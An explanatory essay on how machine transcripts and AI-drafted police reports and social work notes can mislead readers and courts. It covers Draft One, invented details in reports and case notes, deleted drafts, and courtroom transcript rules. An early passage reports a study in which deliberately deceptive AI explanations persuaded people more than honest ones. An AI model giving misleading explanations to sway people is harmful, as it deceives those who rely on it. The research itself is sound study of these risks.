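*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) reports that people overestimated how often a language model was right when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect how confident the model was, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

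*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,192 people. A deliberately misleading AI verdict was more persuasive with an explanation than without one, and misleading explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Length alone may not account for this, because an explanation gives readers reasons as well as more words.

The research on confidence probably applies more directly to machine summaries than the research on length, because summaries are short. "The speaker agreed to pay" gives no hint that the software may have misheard. "The speaker may have agreed to pay, but the recording is unclear" is less pleasant to read, but it would give the reader a reason to check. Hedges would help only if they appeared mainly where the software was likely to be wrong, because a hedge on every line would be no more useful than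 a general disclaimer.

### Visible errors and invisible ones

Viewers think less of a speaker when the subtitles contain obvious mistakes. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, showed 207 people two one-minute clips of men talking about their careers as entrepreneurs. One clip had accurate subtitles, and the other had subtitles from Google Meet, the least accurate of seven services they tried, with an average word error rate of 31%.

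On a five-point scale, viewers rated the speakers about 3.9 on average with accurate subtitles and 3.5 with faulty ones. Ratings of the content fell from about 4.2 to 3.8. Viewers could hear every word, yet the errors made the speakers seem less knowledgeable as well as less clear. The researchers had used AI to give each speaker either an American or an Indian accent, but the accent made no significant difference. Speakers whose accents cause more transcription errors would still get lower ratings more often.

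An earlier experiment found no effect of subtitle errors on ratings, but it compared different speakers, and differences in their appearance or delivery might have hidden an effect. Kadoma and colleagues used the same videos with different subtitles. They didn't test why the ratings fell. Some viewers may have blamed the speaker for the errors, while others may have found the talk harder to follow because the subtitles contradicted it.

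Invisible errors should not lower ratings in this way. If a subtitle turns "I can't recommend it" into "I can recommend it", a viewer who misses the change has no reason to think the speaker was unclear, and may hold the speaker responsible for a recommendation they never made.

Better software could therefore be fairer to speakers and still leave readers less alert to the remaining mistakes. Obvious errors give readers a reason to distrust the text, but they also lower readers' opinion of its accurate content. To measure how much obvious errors protect people from being misled, researchers could compare subtitles with the same number of errors, obvious in one version and plausible in the other, and ask viewers what the speaker said.

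### What tidying removes

People and software also tidy speech they have recognized correctly. For example, a witness might say, "I, um, I think I paid him in, uh, March." Removing the fillers and the repeated word leaves "I think I paid him in March."

This kind of tidying doesn't change the witness's claim, but it may change how sure or honest the witness seems. According to *Listener and reader perceptions of um and uh*, people associate "um" with hesitancy, but also with politeness and thoughtfulness, so a tidy transcript could help or hurt a witness.

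A transcript that includes details of how people spoke does not reliably give readers a fairer impression than a plain one. *The effect of linguistic detail in police interview transcripts* (Tompkinson and Haworth, 2024) used two clips of about two minutes each from the same mock police interview. For each clip, 150 people either heard the recording, read a plain transcript, or read a detailed one that marked pauses, emphasis, overlapping speech, whispering and laughter. They then rated the interviewee on 21 traits.

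For one clip, readers of the plain transcript did not differ significantly from listeners in their ratings of nine traits, including sincerity, credibility and nervousness. Readers of the detailed transcript judged the man more harshly. For the other clip, the plain transcript made him seem more aggressive, agitated, defensive and angry than the recording did, and adding the details made readers' ratings similar to listeners' ratings.

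The length of the pauses may explain the difference. In the clip where details did harm, no pause lasted more than two seconds. When people explained their judgments, listeners mentioned pauses seven times and readers of the detailed transcript mentioned them 39 times. The other clip had silences of up to 7.9 seconds, and listeners mentioned pauses about as often as readers did (34 and 37 times). A transcript can therefore draw attention to short pauses that listeners would ignore, or omit long silences that they would notice.

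Both clips came from one interview with one man, and with so many traits compared, a few differences could be due to chance. But whenever a transcript and its recording gave significantly different impressions of the interviewee, the transcript's was worse.

Joshi, Tompkinson and Harrington studied "um" and "uh" in an experiment they presented in July 2026 at the conference of IAFPA, the forensic phonetics association. They gave 100 people either a recording of a mock police interview or one of three transcripts of it. One transcript had no "um"s or "uh"s, one had all of them, and one had only those longer than 0.4 seconds.

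Readers and listeners differed in how nervous, calm, agitated, relaxed, fearful and anxious they thought the interviewee was. Readers' ratings did not differ significantly among the three transcripts, so losing the voice seems to have mattered more than losing the fillers. But with only about 25 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the fillers.

Readers and listeners reached similar conclusions about whether the interviewee was guilty, but most listeners had little or no confidence in their answer, whereas readers were more confident. Joshi and colleagues report this pattern without a significance test, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, a transcript can make people too sure of their judgment even when every word is correct. Perhaps a voice gives people conflicting impressions that make them hesitate.

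### Does it matter who readers think wrote it?

In two experiments with a total of 1,223 people, Spearing and colleagues found little sign that readers believe machine text because they think machines are accurate, or dismiss it because they have heard that AI makes things up. They used ChatGPT to produce misleading articles in favor of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The wording was the same whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author, "Alex Kennedy". A control group read a text without the misleading arguments.

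In both experiments, people who read the misleading article agreed more with claims in favor of trickle-down economics than the control group did, whichever byline they saw. The article was slightly more influential under ChatGPT's name, but the difference was not significant. The data were only about two and a half to three times as likely if the byline had no effect as if it had one, so a small effect remains possible.

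Some participants first read a warning that AI can repeat human biases and invent evidence. For the article with the ChatGPT byline, the table compares the effects of this warning with those of other messages.

| Message | General trust in AI text | Influence of the article |
|---|---|---|
| Praise of AI's advantages, before the article | No significant change | No significant change |
| Warning about AI, before the article | Lower | No significant change |
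| "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", after the article | No significant change | No significant change |
| Correction of this article, after it | No significant change | Lower |
| Warning before and correction after | Lower | Lower, and no longer significantly above the control group |

The prior warning may have been somewhat useful. In the second experiment, it reduced the article's influence by about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the correction, and the two effects did not differ significantly. The warning also seems to have helped when combined with the correction.

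Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who distrusted AI still didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. Someone reading a transcript of a meeting they missed has the same problem, because knowing that software makes mistakes doesn't tell them which line is wrong. Warnings worked better in the research on witnesses, perhaps because the witnesses had seen the event and could rely on their own memory.

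Labels can matter more for shorter texts. In other research that the paper cites, people rated headlines as less accurate when a label said AI had written them, whether the headlines were true or false. But in the larger history experiment, telling people that ChatGPT had written a summary did not significantly change how many facts they recalled. A label may therefore change how accurate people think a text is without changing how much they remember from it.

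The article experiments can't show whether fluent wording matters, because the same polished text appeared under both bylines. They also measured whether readers agreed with an argument, and readers might be more cautious about a claim that a particular person said something.

### When a summary changes the tone

A summary can influence a decision by making the original seem more positive or negative than it is. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had language models summarize product reviews and media interviews. They used another model to classify each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's classification differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

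UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 60%, though Alessa and colleagues describe it as a 32% increase.

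This is a large effect, but the researchers had deliberately chosen summaries that changed the tone drastically, for example from negative to positive. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), found that only 1.4 to 2.2% of the review summaries went from negative to positive, depending on the model. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would probably make people less keen to buy. The result is therefore a poor guide to how summaries affect shoppers overall.

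A changed classification also doesn't always mean that the summary distorted the original. In one example, a reviewer praised a tablet's apps and design but complained about its storage and battery and decided to return it. The classifier labeled the review neutral and the summary negative. But the summary included both the praise and the decision to return the tablet, so it arguably conveyed the reviewer's conclusion fairly.

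The interviews are closer to the conversations people record at work. In the earlier version, the classification changed in 22 to 26% of the interview summaries, mostly between negative and neutral. A summary could therefore make a serious complaint look routine, or a routine remark look like a complaint. The models were mostly small, and the best known was the old GPT-3.5, so these rates may not apply to current systems.

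The experiment on buyers doesn't separate tone from fluency. The summaries were shorter than the reviews and differed in tone and content. Nobody read a human-written summary with the same change of tone, or an AI summary that kept the tone of the review, so the change of tone could explain the whole gap.

### The missing comparison

The evidence doesn't show how much fluency adds to belief in a false transcript or summary. The direct evidence that claims seem truer when they are easy to process comes from single statements that people had little other way to judge. The experiments with longer texts don't isolate the effect of fluency, because either everyone read equally polished text or the content changed along with the wording. A reasonable guess is that fluency adds little to belief directly and does more harm by removing the oddities that would have prompted a reader to check.

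To test this, researchers would need to keep a false line the same and change only how the transcript around it reads. For example, they could put the false line "I did say I'd pay" in three versions of a transcript.

| Version | Easy to read | Obvious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean transcript | Yes | No |
| Same transcript in faint gray type | No | No |
| Clean type, with obvious but harmless errors in other lines | Mostly | Yes |

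If fewer people believed the false line when it was in faint type, that would mean ease of reading itself affects belief. If belief fell only when other lines contained obvious errors, readers would be treating those errors as a sign that the transcript was unreliable. Some people should also see the correct line, "I didn't say I'd pay", in each version, so that researchers can tell whether a rough transcript helps people recognize mistakes or just makes them doubt everything.

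## What has happened where AI writes police reports and social work notes?

Some American police officers now sign incident reports that a language model drafted from their body-camera recordings, and many British social workers produce case notes in a similar way. People use these documents long after the event. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, officers who testify months or years after an incident typically rely on their reports to get the details right.

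### From body camera to signed report

The best-known product is Draft One, launched in 2024 by Axon, which makes the Taser and dominates the American market for body cameras. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *No Man's Hand*. Speech recognition software transcribes the camera's audio, and the officer enters the type of incident, how serious it was and whether anyone was arrested. A language model, at that time OpenAI's GPT-4, then follows Axon's instructions to turn this information into an account of the background, the officer's actions, the suspect's reaction and the grounds for suspicion.

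The draft reads as if the officer typed it, but it is based only on the recording's audio. Murphy and O'Brien (2024), in *Cops are using AI to write reports*, say that Axon also tried having AI describe the video and found that the technology wasn't ready. If an officer sees a knife and nobody mentions it, the draft will leave it out. Bracketed gaps in the draft prompt the officer to add such details.

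The officer edits the draft, signs a statement and pastes the text into the police records system. By signing, the officer confirms that the report is consistent with their recollection, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. This is a weak check because the officer is the witness, the checker of the software and the legal author of the report, and relies on the same memory in all three roles. The draft may already have distorted that memory, as an AI-written report did in the experiment by Spearing and colleagues. Watching the footage would be a better check, but it could take as long as the incident did.

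Axon offers departments some safeguards, including a minimum amount of editing and deliberate errors that the officer has to find. The Utah Legislature's bill *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) describes such a setting as one that inserts "obvious errors". Finding an obvious error shows that the officer read that part of the draft, but not that the officer would notice a plausible one. EFF also found that a software bug had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

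### A detail the officer did not remember

Sergeant Matt Gilmore of the Oklahoma City police and his dog spent nearly an hour searching for a group of suspects. Writing the report would normally have taken him another 30 to 45 minutes, but the AI tool Draft One produced one in eight seconds. He told Murphy and O'Brien that it was better than he could have written and "100% accurate". It included another officer's mention of the color of the car the suspects had run from, which Gilmore did not remember hearing.

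Most likely, the other officer named the color and the software recorded it correctly. If so, the draft usefully supplied a detail Gilmore had forgotten. But he could not have checked the color from memory. If the software had changed "gray" to "green", he would still have read a plausible color in an otherwise correct report, and a year later in court he might sincerely remember hearing "green".

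The recording would show whether the other officer named the color. If the audio was noisy, someone who hadn't read the report would need to listen to it. To find out whether Gilmore's memory had changed, a lawyer would also need the software's first draft and an account Gilmore gave before reading it. If the color was in the draft but not in his account, any later memory of hearing it probably came from the report. The other officer could also have been wrong about the car.

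Some officers already record something like that early account. In Adams and colleagues' trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, officers learned to describe aloud what they saw and to give a spoken summary on camera. This was meant to improve the draft, but the summary also preserves what the officer remembered before the software suggested anything. A spoken account wouldn't prevent a draft from altering what an officer remembers later, but it would let a court see how the later memory differs. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, therefore seems too pessimistic in considering the contamination of officers' memories unsolvable even in theory.

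### A frog and an absent officer

In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing Draft One when it produced a report saying an officer had turned into a frog. According to FOX 13 News' *Ribbit ribbit!*, the camera had picked up dialogue from the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. Sergeant Rick Keel said that was when the department learned how important it is to correct the drafts.

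Anyone can see that the frog is a mistake, even a prosecutor who was not at the scene. The software may have transcribed the film correctly and gone wrong only in treating it as part of the incident. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the same mistake could have led the report to say that a suspect shouted about a gun, and the report would have looked ordinary.

In a memo that GeekWire dates to September 25, 2024, Daniel Clark, a senior prosecutor in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told local police that his office would not accept reports written with AI. FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use* prints the memo in full. Prosecutors had found that one such report, which Clark called "otherwise excellent", mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. Clark thought that an officer with a lot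 of material to review and a deadline could easily miss this error.

The officer, who certifies the report under penalty of perjury, could also face serious consequences. American prosecutors have to tell the defense about evidence that undermines a police witness's honesty, so they could have to disclose a single false report in later cases where the officer testifies.

Some errors would be hard to spot even for an officer with a good memory. EFF asks what happens when a suspect says "yeah" throughout a conversation just to show that they are listening. An AI draft could turn one "yeah" into agreement or a confession, and an officer who already thinks the suspect is guilty may leave it unchanged, as most participants in the York experiment did with "Yeah I know".

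The frog and the absent officer are anecdotes and don't show how often drafts are wrong. Clark complained that Axon did not track its error rate or how many errors officers had fixed. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, told Murphy and O'Brien that Draft One worked badly in the noisy bar district. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) relays a Forbes investigation of another Axon product, Form One, which fills in police forms. Officers in Lafayette, Indiana, wrote in emails that it got names and license plates wrong even when they were clear in the footage. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product.

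### Do the drafts save time?

Police who use these tools are often enthusiastic. Heber City's chief, Parker Sever, said in KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) that a report could now take about ten minutes instead of an hour. Keel estimated that he saved six to eight hours a week. Axon advertises an 82% time saving, a figure that came from the Fort Collins police. In Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Axon says that Draft One saved 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports in its first year, or 22 minutes per report.

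The Manchester trial found no such saving. Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, then compared the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports. The ranges in the table are calculated from the standard errors they published.

| Reports included | Average without AI | Estimated change with AI | 95% confidence interval |
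|---|---|---|---|
| All | 111 minutes | 30 minutes shorter | 107 shorter to 48 longer |
| All but the longest 5% | 47 minutes | 3 minutes longer | 4 shorter to 10 longer |
| Under four hours | 51 minutes | 2 minutes longer | 6 shorter to 10 longer |
| Under one hour | 30 minutes | No real change | 3 shorter to 4 longer |

The first row is almost useless because a few reports that stayed open for a very long time dominate it. The second and third rows are more informative. They are consistent with a saving of a few minutes, but not with an average saving of 22 minutes. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

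Part of the reason may be that officers also have to enter details of every person they spoke to and every item they collected, and Draft One only wrote the narrative. The trial covered one department in 2024, and newer software may do better. But EFF reports that a trial in Anchorage, Alaska, also found no significant time saving, and the ACLU cites an evaluation of a different AI tool in which each incident took 18.5 minutes longer.

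Even so, when Boehme, Adams and colleagues surveyed the Manchester officers after the trial for *Writing at the speed of hype* (2025), 48% of those who had used Draft One said it saved them time. Lieutenant Matthew Barter, who helped run the trial, told Proof News that the software leaves officers with "a lot less thinking to do", which can feel like saving time.

Thinking less while writing a report could weaken an officer's memory of the incident. An officer who writes from scratch has to recall what happened, while one who corrects a draft mostly has to decide whether each sentence looks right. Brown-Schmidt's work on conversation suggests that recalling something once makes it easier to recall again. Nobody seems to have tested whether officers who use drafts remember incidents less well.

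### Are the reports any better?

In a later experiment, Adams et al. asked 92 officers of sergeant's rank or above to judge 80 reports from the Manchester trial, of which 20 had started as AI drafts. The reviewers, who had approved reports for an average of 21.8 years, gave 354 ratings without knowing which reports involved AI. When asked to guess, they did no better than chance.

The reviewers rated the AI reports significantly lower on accuracy. The ACLU quotes Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, as saying that the difference would move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The AI reports also scored lower on the other five qualities, but their overall quality was not significantly different.

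This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The reviewers rated how accurate the reports seemed, and nobody checked the reports against the footage to count false statements. The accuracy result (p = 0.038) would not be significant after a strict correction for testing six qualities. Adams et al. point out that all six differences went the same way, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. But that figure holds only if the six ratings are independent, and a reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities at once.

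Reviewers rated the AI-drafted reports less accurate and less complete than the others, but approved about 22% of both kinds. The ACLU takes the ratings as a sign that polished AI writing does not fool experienced supervisors. That may be right, but the approval rates are more worrying, because the reviewers' doubts did not make them less likely to approve the AI reports.

The AI reports also had longer words and scored as less readable than those officers wrote themselves, unlike the ChatGPT history summaries that Karell and colleagues tested. If the AI reports persuade people, it may be because they sound official rather than are easy to read.

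Supervisors in Manchester surveyed by Boehme and colleagues noticed improvements in the quality and completeness of reports, but they knew that their department was trying out AI, which may have influenced them. Axon's own study found better terminology and coherence and no loss of completeness or neutrality, but Adams and colleagues say the findings need independent confirmation.

A report that a tired officer writes without AI may also be wrong. Andrew Ferguson, the law professor who wrote *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, told Murphy and O'Brien that it is still an open question whether AI-drafted or officer-written reports are more reliable. To answer it, researchers would need to compare both kinds with the footage, statement by statement.

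Police departments are already using AI to draft reports. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) describes pilots from San Francisco to Georgia, and Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) reports in October that understaffed departments in Michigan are using Draft One. Departments differ in how far they trust it. In 2024, Oklahoma City allowed it only for minor incidents without an arrest, while Lafayette allowed it for any case. The police in Kennewick, Washington, bought Axon's AI features but told Proof News that they had not switched them on because they had yet to decide when officers should use them.

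### Deleted drafts and the laws about them

When EFF investigated Draft One in 2025, the software did not keep its drafts, so the original was lost once an officer had pasted the text into another records system and closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the software or the officer had written.

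Another Axon representative compared this to word processing, where nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF objects that a typed report has one author, while an AI-assisted one combines the work of a company's software and an officer. The objection seems right, because a saved AI draft would show which statements came from somewhere other than the officer's memory, whereas an early version of an officer's own report would show only how the officer's wording changed. Running the software again is not a reliable substitute for saving the draft, because it might word the report differently.

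Without the software's draft, an officer who missed an error when checking a report cannot prove that the software introduced it, and an officer who lied can blame the software. In 2025, police in Lafayette told EFF that they could not list which of their reports had started in Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could, because it puts a disclosure in each report that did. A search for the product's name found more than 3,000 reports from a period of about four months.

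California now requires police to keep the first draft of an official report written with AI. According to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the governor approved the law, Senate Bill 524, on October 10, 2025, effective January 1, 2026. Under Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663*, the report must name the AI program, carry the officer's signature and state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." According to the California State Senate, police must keep the draft for as long as the final report and identify the footage it was based on.

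Anyone with access to both versions can therefore see what the officer changed. In a case like Gilmore's, the draft would show that the software had supplied the color of the car, and the footage would show whether it was right. FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* defines a first draft as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence", which might not cover a second draft that introduced an error. The law also doesn't require officers to record what they remember before they read the draft.

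The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is less strict. It requires each police agency to have a policy on generative AI. Reports written with generative AI must contain a disclaimer, and the author must certify that they reviewed the report for accuracy. The law does not require anyone to keep the draft or check the report against the recording.

The 2026 bill would have made Utah agencies publish which safeguards they used and whether officers could switch them off. FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) records that the state senate passed it 28 to 0, but the house sent it back in March and it did not become law.

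### Invented suicidal thoughts in a social work summary

Social workers in Britain use similar software to turn conversations with clients into notes, summaries and assessments. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, published a study of these tools in February 2026. By then 85 local authorities were using them, according to CARE (2026), a Christian charity. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute spoke to 39 social workers from 17 authorities for the study.

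Many of the social workers liked the tools and said they saved time. Parker (2026), writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice?*, thinks the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care. Social workers who aren't taking notes may also listen better, which could help them remember the visit.

One social worker, however, received a summary indicating that a client was thinking about suicide. The social worker said the client had not talked about suicide at any point, Social Work Today reports. This invention is far more dangerous than an obviously absurd one, because social workers often deal with people in distress, and a colleague who read the summary later would have no reason to find it odd. It could lead to an unnecessary intervention, or count against a parent whose ability to care for a child was in question.

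In this case the social worker remembered the conversation well enough to spot the error. A social worker who wrote up several visits at the end of the week might have been less sure and left it in, thinking the software had recorded a remark they had missed. The study relied on social workers' accounts, so it can't show how common such errors are and would not include any that nobody noticed.

The institute found that social workers take full responsibility for what the tools write but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are, according to a quotation in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. Two social workers could therefore sign the same kind of note after very different amounts of checking. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that social workers could face professional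 or legal consequences for errors.

Careful checking of individual notes would still miss some problems. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* describes research on AI summaries of case notes, in which words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often for men than for women. The summaries were more likely to leave out women's needs or describe them in milder terms. A social worker could find nothing false in any one of these summaries, and the pattern becomes visible only when somebody compares many summaries of men and women with similar needs. LSE notes that some models did this and others did not, and that it is unclear which models councils use.

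### When a family court needs the recording

An invented statement in a case note can become evidence in a family court, where judges may have to decide whether a child should stay with their parents. Ellen Lefley, a lawyer at the legal charity JUSTICE, discusses this risk in Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*. Some of the tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. If a note says a parent talked about suicide and the parent tells the court they didn't, there may be no recording left to check.

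American police who use Draft One have body-camera footage but may no longer have the AI's draft, so a court can find out what was said but not whether the officer or the AI introduced an error. A family court may have the social worker's finished note but no way to find out what was said. The social worker can testify, but after months of working from the note, they may remember it better than the visit. If they approved an AI note and later repeat it from memory, the note and the testimony should not count as two pieces of evidence.

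Lefley points out that missing audio could also help people who are lying. A parent who did make a damaging remark could blame the software, knowing nobody can prove otherwise. Lawyers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Before these tools existed, parents could dispute a social worker's handwritten notes, and courts had to decide whom to believe without a recording. But a judge could at least assume the notes contained what the social worker had heard or believed. An AI note may contain a false statement even when both the parent and the social worker are honest.

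In criminal cases, the police and the Crown Prosecution Service in England and Wales already stress the importance of keeping the original audio when they use AI to transcribe it. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, families and regulators to agree on standards for family cases too. Lefley thinks it is unrealistic to expect software companies to make the change themselves.

Keeping every recording forever would be expensive, and these recordings contain some of the most private conversations people have. A reasonable compromise would be to keep each one until the family has read the note and had time to dispute it, and longer if the case goes to court. Thirty days is too short if the parent first sees the note in the court papers.

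## How do courts handle transcripts that may mislead the people they are meant to help?

Criminal courts usually have the recording. Under the rules in several English-speaking countries, the recording is the evidence of what somebody said, and the transcript is only an aid to hearing it. Linguists have studied these rules most closely in Australia, where the detectives who investigated a case often provide the transcript of a secret recording.

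### Why detectives may write the transcript

In *Butera* (1987), the leading Australian case, the High Court considered recorded conversations in languages other than English. It held that jurors could have a written version, but "not as evidence of the conversation". McMahon and Fraser (2023) explain in *Transcripts of indistinct audio recordings* that the recording is the best evidence of the conversation, and that the law treats understanding speech as common knowledge, so the jury decides what the words are.

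When a hidden microphone has recorded a whisper under engine noise, jurors need more than common knowledge to understand what was said. Witnesses normally have to be experts to give an opinion, so Australian courts treat investigating police as "ad hoc experts", who are supposed to have gained their expertise by listening to the particular recording many times.

There are sensible reasons for this rule. In *Why "Ad Hoc Experts" Should Not Provide Transcripts of Indistinct Forensic Audio*, French and Fraser (2018) accept that investigators can often make out more of a bad recording than other people can, and that other people hear more once they have the investigators' transcript. French, a phonetician, supported the practice when he gave evidence in Australian courts in the 1990s. He changed his mind partly because he kept seeing police transcripts that were highly incriminating and demonstrably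 wrong.

French and Fraser think detectives hear more in a recording mainly because they know the names, the places and the suspected plan, and so know what to expect. In their view, the law is wrong to attribute this mainly to repeated listening. If repetition were the main cause, strangers who played the recording as often should hear the same words. But in Fraser's experiment with the invented phrase "Adelaide bank account", people who listened just as many times without having the phrase suggested to them rarely wrote it down.

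What detectives know about a case may be correct, and it can help them recognize the name of a street or a person's nickname. French and Fraser therefore want police to contribute to transcripts without being in charge of them. But a detective may also know things that the jury is not allowed to hear. Suppose an informant has said that the suspect buried a gun, and the judge has excluded the tip. If the tip leads the detective to hear "gun" in a mumble and write it in the transcript, the excluded information reaches the jury anyway, and nobody can cross-examine the informant about it.

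### Checks by people who have already read the words

Courts do not assume that police transcripts are right. The defense is expected to check the transcript and agree on a version with the prosecution. If they can't agree, the judge listens to the recording. The judge tells jurors that the recording is the evidence, and that they should listen carefully and trust what they hear if it differs from the transcript.

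Linguists object that these checks, though they look reasonable, don't protect anyone from priming. The defense has a strong motive to find mistakes, the judge has no stake in the answer, and the instruction leaves the decision with the jury. But by the time lawyers, judges and jurors play the recording, they have usually read the disputed words or know what they are. French and Fraser add that even people who reject a transcript may still be influenced by it.

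The instruction to jurors works only if a juror hears something different from the transcript. A juror who reads "we made a pact", then plays the whispered recording and hears the same words, has followed the instruction. The juror will also feel that the recording has confirmed the transcript, although the transcript may be the only reason they heard those words.

Harrington describes a contradiction in what courts ask of juries. Jurors are given a transcript because they can't understand the recording without it, so they can't also judge whether the transcript is accurate. They would have to check it against what they can hear unaided, which may be almost nothing.

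Instructing jurors to check the transcript against the recording makes sense if they can follow most of the speech unaided. The check is circular only for passages that nobody can make out without the transcript, but those are often the ones in dispute.

Justice Kaye of the Supreme Court of Victoria faced the problem of potentially misleading transcripts in 2021, before the retrial of Jason Roberts for the murder of two police officers. An outside agency had transcribed secret recordings of Roberts, and investigating detectives had reviewed and amended the transcripts. Two forensic linguists from the United Kingdom gave evidence for the defense that people with an interest in a recording should not produce its transcript. According to McMahon and Fraser, the judge gave the transcripts "particularly limited weight". He then listened to the relevant passages himself and ruled on the disputed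 words.

Kaye accepted much of the criticism of the transcripts, but his remedy, listening for himself, was open to the same criticism. A judge has to know what the prosecution says is on a recording to decide whether a jury could hear it there. The judges who listened to David Bain's emergency call were in the same position. Kaye may have been right about every passage, but his own listening could not confirm it.

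The case is also relevant to machine transcripts. ASR software, like an outside agency, works without a theory of what happened, but a detective who corrects the draft may be guided by one and replace an innocent error with an incriminating one.

### Does the system catch its mistakes?

Some errors come to light before trial. In one case French and Fraser describe, a police transcript read "shot a man to kill" where experts found the speaker had said "showed the man the ticket". A defender of the present rules could fairly say that they are supposed to work this way: the police produce a first transcript, somebody disputes it, and an expert settles the matter.

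French and Fraser reply that other wrong transcripts have passed every check and reached juries, and that the known cases are a small part of a far larger problem. That is plausible, since nobody disputes an error that everyone hears as correct, but the size of the problem has not been measured. Fraser told a House of Lords inquiry in September 2025 that her research group had tried several times to count the cases (Public Services Committee, *Police transcription*, 2025). There is no database of trials with indistinct audio from which to draw a sample. The group was starting a new project to find out how many cases there are.

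The obvious remedies also have problems. If jurors hear bad audio with no transcript, they may not understand it, or each may imagine something different. If the defense hires its own expert, the jury hears that opinion after reading the original transcript. The expert may also have to say that nobody can tell what the speaker said. French and Fraser compare a very poor recording to a smudged fingerprint. When experts find a print inconclusive, courts don't let a detective identify it and leave the jury to decide whether the detective is right.

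Harrington advises against giving a jury two competing transcripts, because jurors may favor whichever they see first, and that will often be the prosecution's. Whoever settles the dispute should do so before the trial. Harrington doesn't think judges are well placed to do it, since they are as open to priming as anyone else.

French and Fraser instead propose teams of transcribers who work for the police or another public body but are isolated from investigations and learn about the case only in stages, as forensic experts already do. McMahon and Fraser suggest an independent service in each Australian state and territory, which would finish its work before the trial process begins. This approach would keep the detective's expectations out of the first draft and record when each later reading appeared, though the transcript could still contain errors.

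Australian judges have taken the criticism seriously but acted slowly. Linguists sent them a "call to action" in 2017. In late 2019, four judges spent a day with linguists, police and prosecutors, accepted that the concerns were valid and recommended further investigation. Judges, lawyers and linguists at a workshop in October 2022 agreed that the law should change. By August 2023, a working group set up by the Supreme Court of Victoria was considering the question.

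### Reading the suspect's words aloud

In England and Wales, jurors often can't compare the transcript of a police interview with the recording, because nobody plays it to them. Kate Haworth, a linguist and former barrister, told the Public Services Committee that instead the prosecutor reads out the suspect's answers and a police officer, not necessarily the one who conducted the interview, reads out the questions.

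Lord Blencathra, a member of the committee, introduced the regulations on tape-recording police interviews as a minister in the 1990s. He said everyone had assumed that courts would play the tapes. Haworth tried to find out why they don't and suspected that the habit dated from when courts had cassettes and bad speakers. No rule requires courts to use a transcript instead, but the Criminal Justice Act 2003 allows one into evidence as a copy of the recording. Haworth considers this a mistake because a transcript leaves out how the person spoke.

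The inquiry, which began in July 2025, covered interviews with suspects and witnesses as well as indistinct recordings. The linguists told it that the 43 police forces have no common standard for transcripts. One force with 14 full-time transcribers produces 80 to 90 transcripts a week. Haworth met a transcriber there who had stopped using question marks after an officer once told her to leave them out. Nobody who later joined her group used them either. Transcribers elsewhere in the same force put a question mark after everything an officer said, which could make an accusation look like a question.

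In another case, it was unclear whether anybody had checked the transcripts. The typists formally presented them as accurate but sent them to the interviewing officers with a note asking for a check. The officers thought they were not allowed to alter a document that somebody else had certified.

Some transcripts also mix exact words with summary, which can hide what a suspect said. In England, jurors are sometimes allowed to hold it against defendants if they rely in court on something they did not mention to the police. Haworth pointed out that a suspect may have mentioned it and a typist may have left it out when summarizing. A language model that shortens interviews could cause the same injustice by omitting such a detail, even if everything it kept was accurate.

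### What barristers and police said in reply

The barristers who gave evidence two weeks later saw much less of a problem. Harpreet Sandhu, for the Bar Council, told the Public Services Committee that the three legal witnesses had looked for a Court of Appeal case on a possible miscarriage of justice caused by a bad recording or transcript, and had found none. Sam Skinner, for the Criminal Bar Association, could not recall a problem with the accuracy of a suspect's interview transcript in 18 years.

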